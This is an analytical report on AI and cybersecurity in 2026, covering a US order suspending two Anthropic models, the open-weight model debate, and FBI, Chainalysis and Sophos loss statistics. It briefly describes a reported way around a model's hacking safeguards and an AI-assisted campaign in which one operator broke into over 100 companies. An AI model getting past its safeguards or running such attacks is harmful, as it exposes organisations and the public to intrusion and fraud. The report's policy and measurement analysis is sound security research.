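Defenders can quickly lose access to a closed model, as a US government order showed in June 2026. On the evening of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models. Claude Fable 5 was a commercial model with strong safeguards against hacking, and Claude Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest model for security work, available only to vetted users. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that an official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

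The order gave no specific reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method, as Anthropic describes it, was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Defenders make this kind of request every day. Anthropic said the method had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too.

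Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. Its organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories argued that people could do the same work with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models or the Chinese Kimi 2.7 (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). If so, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could switch to another model.

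The government had a better case for caution about Mythos 5. Stamos himself said that only the Mythos models could turn a discovered flaw into a fully automatic attack. Anthropic also expected someone to find a general way around its safeguards eventually, although testers had not found one in thousands of hours of trying. But officials would have needed to show that the method they had seen unlocked Mythos-like abilities, and Anthropic said it knew of no case where the method had done so.

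A rule based on nationality also fits the problem badly, because a criminal may be American and a defender may be a water company in Japan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* argues that the United States should want its allies to protect their infrastructure, partly because American bases in Japan depend on local power and water.

Two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). Fortune (2026) described these partners as a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The more dangerous model came back first because its users were easier to vet. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced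 that both models were available again the next day, 19 days after defenders lost access to Fable 5.

### The dispute over open weights

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way. This guarantees defenders continued access, but it is also the main objection of people worried about misuse. The issue became urgent in July, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered acting against such models.

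More than 200 companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face, responded with a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that open models let many teams find and fix flaws. They say closed models carry risks too, because thieves can steal them, outsiders cannot see how they fail, and relying on a few of them means that one failure affects a great many people. The signatories accept that developers lose control of an open model once they release it, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

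Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thinks that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses. He does think open models may be riskier than closed ones, because it is very hard to put safeguards on them or monitor their use. Forlini reports that he has said government restrictions may be necessary, but to address this risk he proposes mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He acknowledges that this would work only if China took part.

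Amodei and the signatories disagree most clearly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories think it does, while Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. In his example, a capable model might help somebody make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. The argument partly applies to software, because makers can release a patch much faster than that but customers may take months to install it. Neither Amodei nor the signatories measure which side benefits more in computer security.

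Both sides also have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that makers of closed models would gain from rules that hold back open ones, and that critics such as the administration's adviser David Sacks call this regulatory capture. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run them.

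Experience in 2026 supports part of each case. Hugging Face got help from an open model when closed ones refused. The Cairn operator used models from DeepSeek, and Britain's NCSC also saw attackers using cheap open models. The researcher Jessica Ji told Forlini that open models can be harder to set up but cost less. The lower cost suits an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets. Attackers already have the existing open models, so a new restriction on using them would mostly affect people who obey it. Releasing a much stronger open model is a different decision, because it would give every attacker something new and nobody could reverse it.

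How much time that leaves depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In the latest estimate, from July, Amodei said that copying from American models can bring China's best to "within a few months of the US frontier". He was describing Chinese models in general, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. AISI estimated in February that the length of security task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a gap of three to six months would mean open models can complete tasks about 40% to 65% as long as the leading closed models can.

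If the gap is six months, defenders could also expect a head start of at most six months from keeping a new model closed. At their pace between May and November, open-source maintainers would release roughly 600 patches in that time, far too few to clear the backlog from Project Glasswing.

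## Loss statistics: has cyber damage risen with AI capability?

Americans reported losing about five times as much money to internet crime in 2025 as in 2020. Most of the money went to fraudsters who persuaded their victims to send it, and losses grew fastest before ChatGPT came out, so the large gains in AI capability over the same years may not explain the increase.

### The FBI's totals

The FBI collects these reports through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the yearly totals, from which the increases follow:

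| Year | Reported losses | Increase | Percentage increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | $2.7 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | $3.4 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $2.2 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $4.1 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $4.3 billion | 26% |

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it can't explain the large rises of 2021 and 2022. Percentage growth has been slower since then, although the two largest increases in dollars came in 2024 and 2025.

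Complaints rose by only 27% between 2020 and 2025, to just over a million, while the average loss per complaint nearly quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,700. If chatbots had mainly let criminals reach more people, complaints should have risen faster. Chatbots could also help a criminal get more from each victim, for example by keeping up a convincing conversation for months, but the average doesn't show how much of the increase came from this rather than from other causes, such as the spread of cryptocurrency.

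Online fraud made up 85% of the 2025 losses. Investment fraud cost victims $8.6 billion, most of it through fake cryptocurrency schemes. Organised groups in Southeast Asia run many of these schemes, using trafficked people as forced labour.

Break-ins account for very little of the total. The FBI groups five types of crime as "cyber threats": ransomware, data breaches at organisations, malware, networks of hijacked computers, and the hijacking of phone numbers. Together they cost victims $518 million in 2025, or 2.5% of all reported losses. Personal data breaches, some of which also start with a break-in, accounted for another $1.3 billion. If losses from the five types doubled, the total would rise by 2.5%, about a tenth of its actual rise in 2025. We can therefore learn something from the total about AI and fraud, but almost nothing about models that find software flaws.

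### What the "AI-related" label means

In 2025 the FBI labelled 22,364 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses. The label is new, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. The label means only that the complaint mentions AI.

SecureWorld's *FBI*, an article for security professionals, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", because victims often fail to notice AI. Investment scams account for $632 million of the labelled losses, which is only 7% of all investment fraud, and the FBI also believes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. This is a good reason not to treat 4% as a ceiling.

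The true figure could also be lower than 4%. A fraudster who promises profits from an "AI trading robot" may not use any AI, yet the victim's complaint would fit the FBI's definition. When a criminal does use a chatbot, the same scam might have worked with a human-written script, in which case the AI caused no extra loss. Sundriyal and colleagues describe these complaints as involving "AI-enabled fraud", which goes further than the definition.

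Suppose AI was only the bait in a quarter of the labelled losses, and half of the rest would have happened without AI. AI would then have caused $335 million of the labelled losses. Its share of all losses would be 1.6% if it caused none of the unlabelled losses, and 6.4% if it caused 5% of them. These assumptions are invented, but both results are consistent with the FBI's data.

The label is least useful for break-ins. A victim may notice an odd-sounding voice on the phone, but encrypted files look the same whether a person or an AI agent broke in. Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints have the label, and those 16 reported no losses.

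*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America estimates true losses in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have multiplied the FBI's data by a fixed factor to account for unreported crimes. Its total may be closer to the truth, but it is not independent evidence of AI's share.

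### Did cheap chatbots bring a flood of fraud?

Saxe argued that chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes had brought far less fraud than people predicted. A reader disagreed, citing "a pretty consistent 20-30% increase" in the FBI's loss totals each year since 2020. Losses did rise every year, but only the 2023 and 2025 increases fall in that range, and the two largest came before these tools were widely available.

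The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* makes it possible to compare particular kinds of fraud:

| Type of crime | Change in complaints, 2024 to 2025 | Change in losses | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | −1% | +208% | $216 million |
| Fake payment instructions to businesses | +16% | +10% | $3.05 billion |
| Romance and similar scams | +29% | +38% | $929 million |
| Investment fraud | +52% | +32% | $8.65 billion |
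| Lottery and inheritance scams | +52% | +90% | $194 million |
| Impersonation of officials | +87% | +97% | $798 million |

Fluent chatbots most obviously help with phishing, yet the number of phishing complaints hardly changed. Romance scams also depend on conversation, but their losses grew more slowly than those from lottery and inheritance scams. This pattern does not suggest that chatbots were the main cause of the growth in losses, though it can't rule them out, since almost any scam can use one.

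Voice cloning seems to have caused very little financial loss. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Even if criminals had cloned a voice in every case, these scams would account for only about 0.02% of all losses.

A large number of scam messages can also do little damage. In 2024 the FBI received 59,271 complaints about fake demands for road tolls, but the losses came to $129,624, or about $2 per complaint. Most people who complained had presumably recognised the message as a scam.

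To work out what AI added, we would need to know how much would have been lost to fraud without it. If losses had otherwise grown by 10% a year from 2022, they would have reached $13.7 billion in 2025, and AI could account for the remaining $7.2 billion. If they would have grown anyway at 27% a year, their actual average rate, AI added nothing. If they would have kept growing at the 2020 to 2022 rate of 57% a year, AI would appear to have prevented $19 billion of fraud. That last result is hard to believe, but we can't rule it out from the totals alone.

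Saxe is right that there was no sudden jump when these tools arrived, and the critic is right that fraud has become much more costly. AI may also have helped criminals in a way that loss figures don't measure. A scam operation that replaces some of its workers with chatbots makes more profit even if its victims lose the same amount.

### Ransomware: more victims but no more money

Researchers can trace ransomware payments because criminals usually demand cryptocurrency, and the transactions are public. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) put payments worldwide at $820 million in 2025, down 8% from $892 million in 2024. Over the same period, the number of victims that ransomware groups claimed rose 50%.

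The 8% fall will probably disappear, because Chainalysis keeps finding payments that it had missed. Its first estimate for 2024 was only $813 million. It expects the 2025 figure to approach or exceed $900 million. A total of $900 million would be a rise of 0.89%, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, so payments were roughly flat.

The 50% rise in victims is also doubtful. The figure comes from leak sites, where criminals name organisations to pressure them. The security company Arete told Chainalysis that some groups had reposted old victims or copied names from other groups' sites. The lists could also have grown because a smaller share of victims paid. Computing reports that this share fell from 63.8% in 2024 to 28% in 2025. If criminals listed only the victims who refused to pay, 1,000 attacks would have produced 362 names in 2024 and 720 in 2025, about twice as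 many. Real groups don't follow this rule consistently, so lower payment rates probably explain only part of the rise.

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 6,256 victims from January to June 2026, 45% more than in the first half of 2025. Growth was no faster than the year before, even though AI models improved greatly in between.

The average price of access to a victim's network also fell, from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures that the company Darkweb IQ gave Chainalysis. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to automation, AI-assisted tools and a glut of stolen passwords. But total payments did not rise, which fits Herley's view that getting money out of an attack is harder than getting in. Corsin Camichel, who runs the service that counted the 2025 victims, concluded that attackers are "working harder for diminishing returns".

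Victims may still be losing more. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused an estimated $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times all the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced that year. The FBI recorded only $32 million in ransomware losses, up from $12 million in 2024, but it normally leaves out lost business, staff time and outside repair work, and some victims report no loss at all. Insurance claims can include these costs, but only for firms whose policies cover them.

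### Exploited vulnerabilities

Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous 12 months. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability at 18% of them, down from 32% a year earlier. Malicious email and phishing together accounted for half. If flaw-finding models were driving ransomware, the share of attacks that begin with an exploit should have risen.

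The share fell by enough that, even if total attacks had risen by 45%, as Flashpoint's count suggests, the number that began with an exploit would have fallen by about 18%. The survey relies on what staff believe happened, and it covers a period before the AI-run campaigns of autumn 2026.

Flaw-finding has meanwhile grown a great deal. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes NOVA, an AI system from Palo Alto Networks that confirmed 14,090 flaws in open-source software in two months, nearly all of them previously unreported. VulnCheck counted only about 12% more newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in an average half of 2025. Zero-days are especially hard to count because a successful one may stay secret for years, as EternalBlue did.

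| Measure | Latest change | What it covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI losses | Up 26% in 2025 | Complaints to IC3, mostly from the United States | Published the following year |
| Ransom payments traced by Chainalysis | Roughly flat in 2025 | Payments it has linked to ransomware | Additions continue for a year or more |
| Leak-site victims counted by Flashpoint | Up 45% in the first half of 2026 | Organisations that criminals name | Criminals decide when to name a victim |
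| Ransomware that began with an exploit, from Sophos | Down 14 percentage points | Organisations in a survey | Attacks up to a year old |
| Newly exploited vulnerabilities, from VulnCheck | Up about 12% in the first half of 2026 | Flaws with evidence of attacks | Evidence can appear years later |

### How flat losses can hide large changes

Loss totals also depend on how many victims report. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that the FBI's figures rely entirely on the complaints it receives, and that an unknown number of victims never report. If the reported share of losses rose from 10% to 12%, recorded losses would rise by 20% even if actual losses stayed the same. Better detection similarly raises the number of recorded break-ins.

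Defenders can also lower the loss figures. The FBI estimates that Operation Level Up, which warns victims of ongoing cryptocurrency scams, has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024. The totals exclude prevented losses, so they understate what criminals could have taken.

Suppose attackers make 400 attempts a year against a group of firms, 10% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. AI then lets the attackers make four times as many attempts and doubles their chance of success. The firms also adopt AI, which cuts the chance of success to an eighth of what it would otherwise be.

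| Who uses AI | Attempts | Chance of success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400 | 10% | $2 million |
| Attackers only | 1,600 | 20% | $16 million |
| Defenders only | 400 | 1.25% | $250,000 |
| Both | 1,600 | 2.5% | $2 million |

Losses are the same in the first and last rows, so the total alone hides AI's effects. Attackers' use of AI adds $1.75 million a year to the firms' losses compared with the third row, and the firms' own use cuts them by $14 million a year compared with the second. If the firms paid $1 million a year for the new defences, they would be worse off than before AI, but loss statistics wouldn't show this because they don't include spending on security.

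Flat losses would also give a false sense of safety to a firm that had not adopted the defences. Its chance of suffering a successful attack would be 20%, as in the second row, while the average for all firms stayed much lower.

### Attack frequency since February 2026

In the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), Bengio and colleagues judged that AI was contributing to faster and larger attacks but that its exact effect on their frequency "remains unknown". They thought AI had very likely contributed to a rise in phishing and deepfakes. They thought its contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably less important than other causes.

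They argued that AI is clearly capable of phishing and that several sources had reported criminals using it for that purpose. This is good evidence of use but weaker evidence of effect, since criminals may be using AI in place of older tools. Phishing complaints to the FBI were flat in 2025, which is a reason for caution.

Some of their findings are now out of date. In February, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish, but the Cairn campaign has since come close. It also suggests how AI could change the number of attacks. A single Cairn operator broke into more than 100 companies in roughly three weeks. The FBI received 3,963 complaints about data breaches at organisations in 2025, or about 230 every three weeks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Cairn victims were in four countries and many may never file a complaint, but a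 few dozen such operators could clearly change the national count.

AI has therefore probably increased attempts to break into ordinary websites. Britain's NCSC also saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. Neither finding shows that attacks overall have become more frequent, because some of these attackers may have done the same work by hand before. The effect on total losses is still unknown, because Flashpoint's count ends in June and the FBI's first loss figures for autumn 2026 will not appear until 2027.

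Researchers could measure attempted attacks more reliably by running the same decoy servers, with the same monitoring, for several years. The count would not depend on victims reporting attacks or criminals claiming them. However, it would not show how many of the attackers used AI or how much money they made from real victims.
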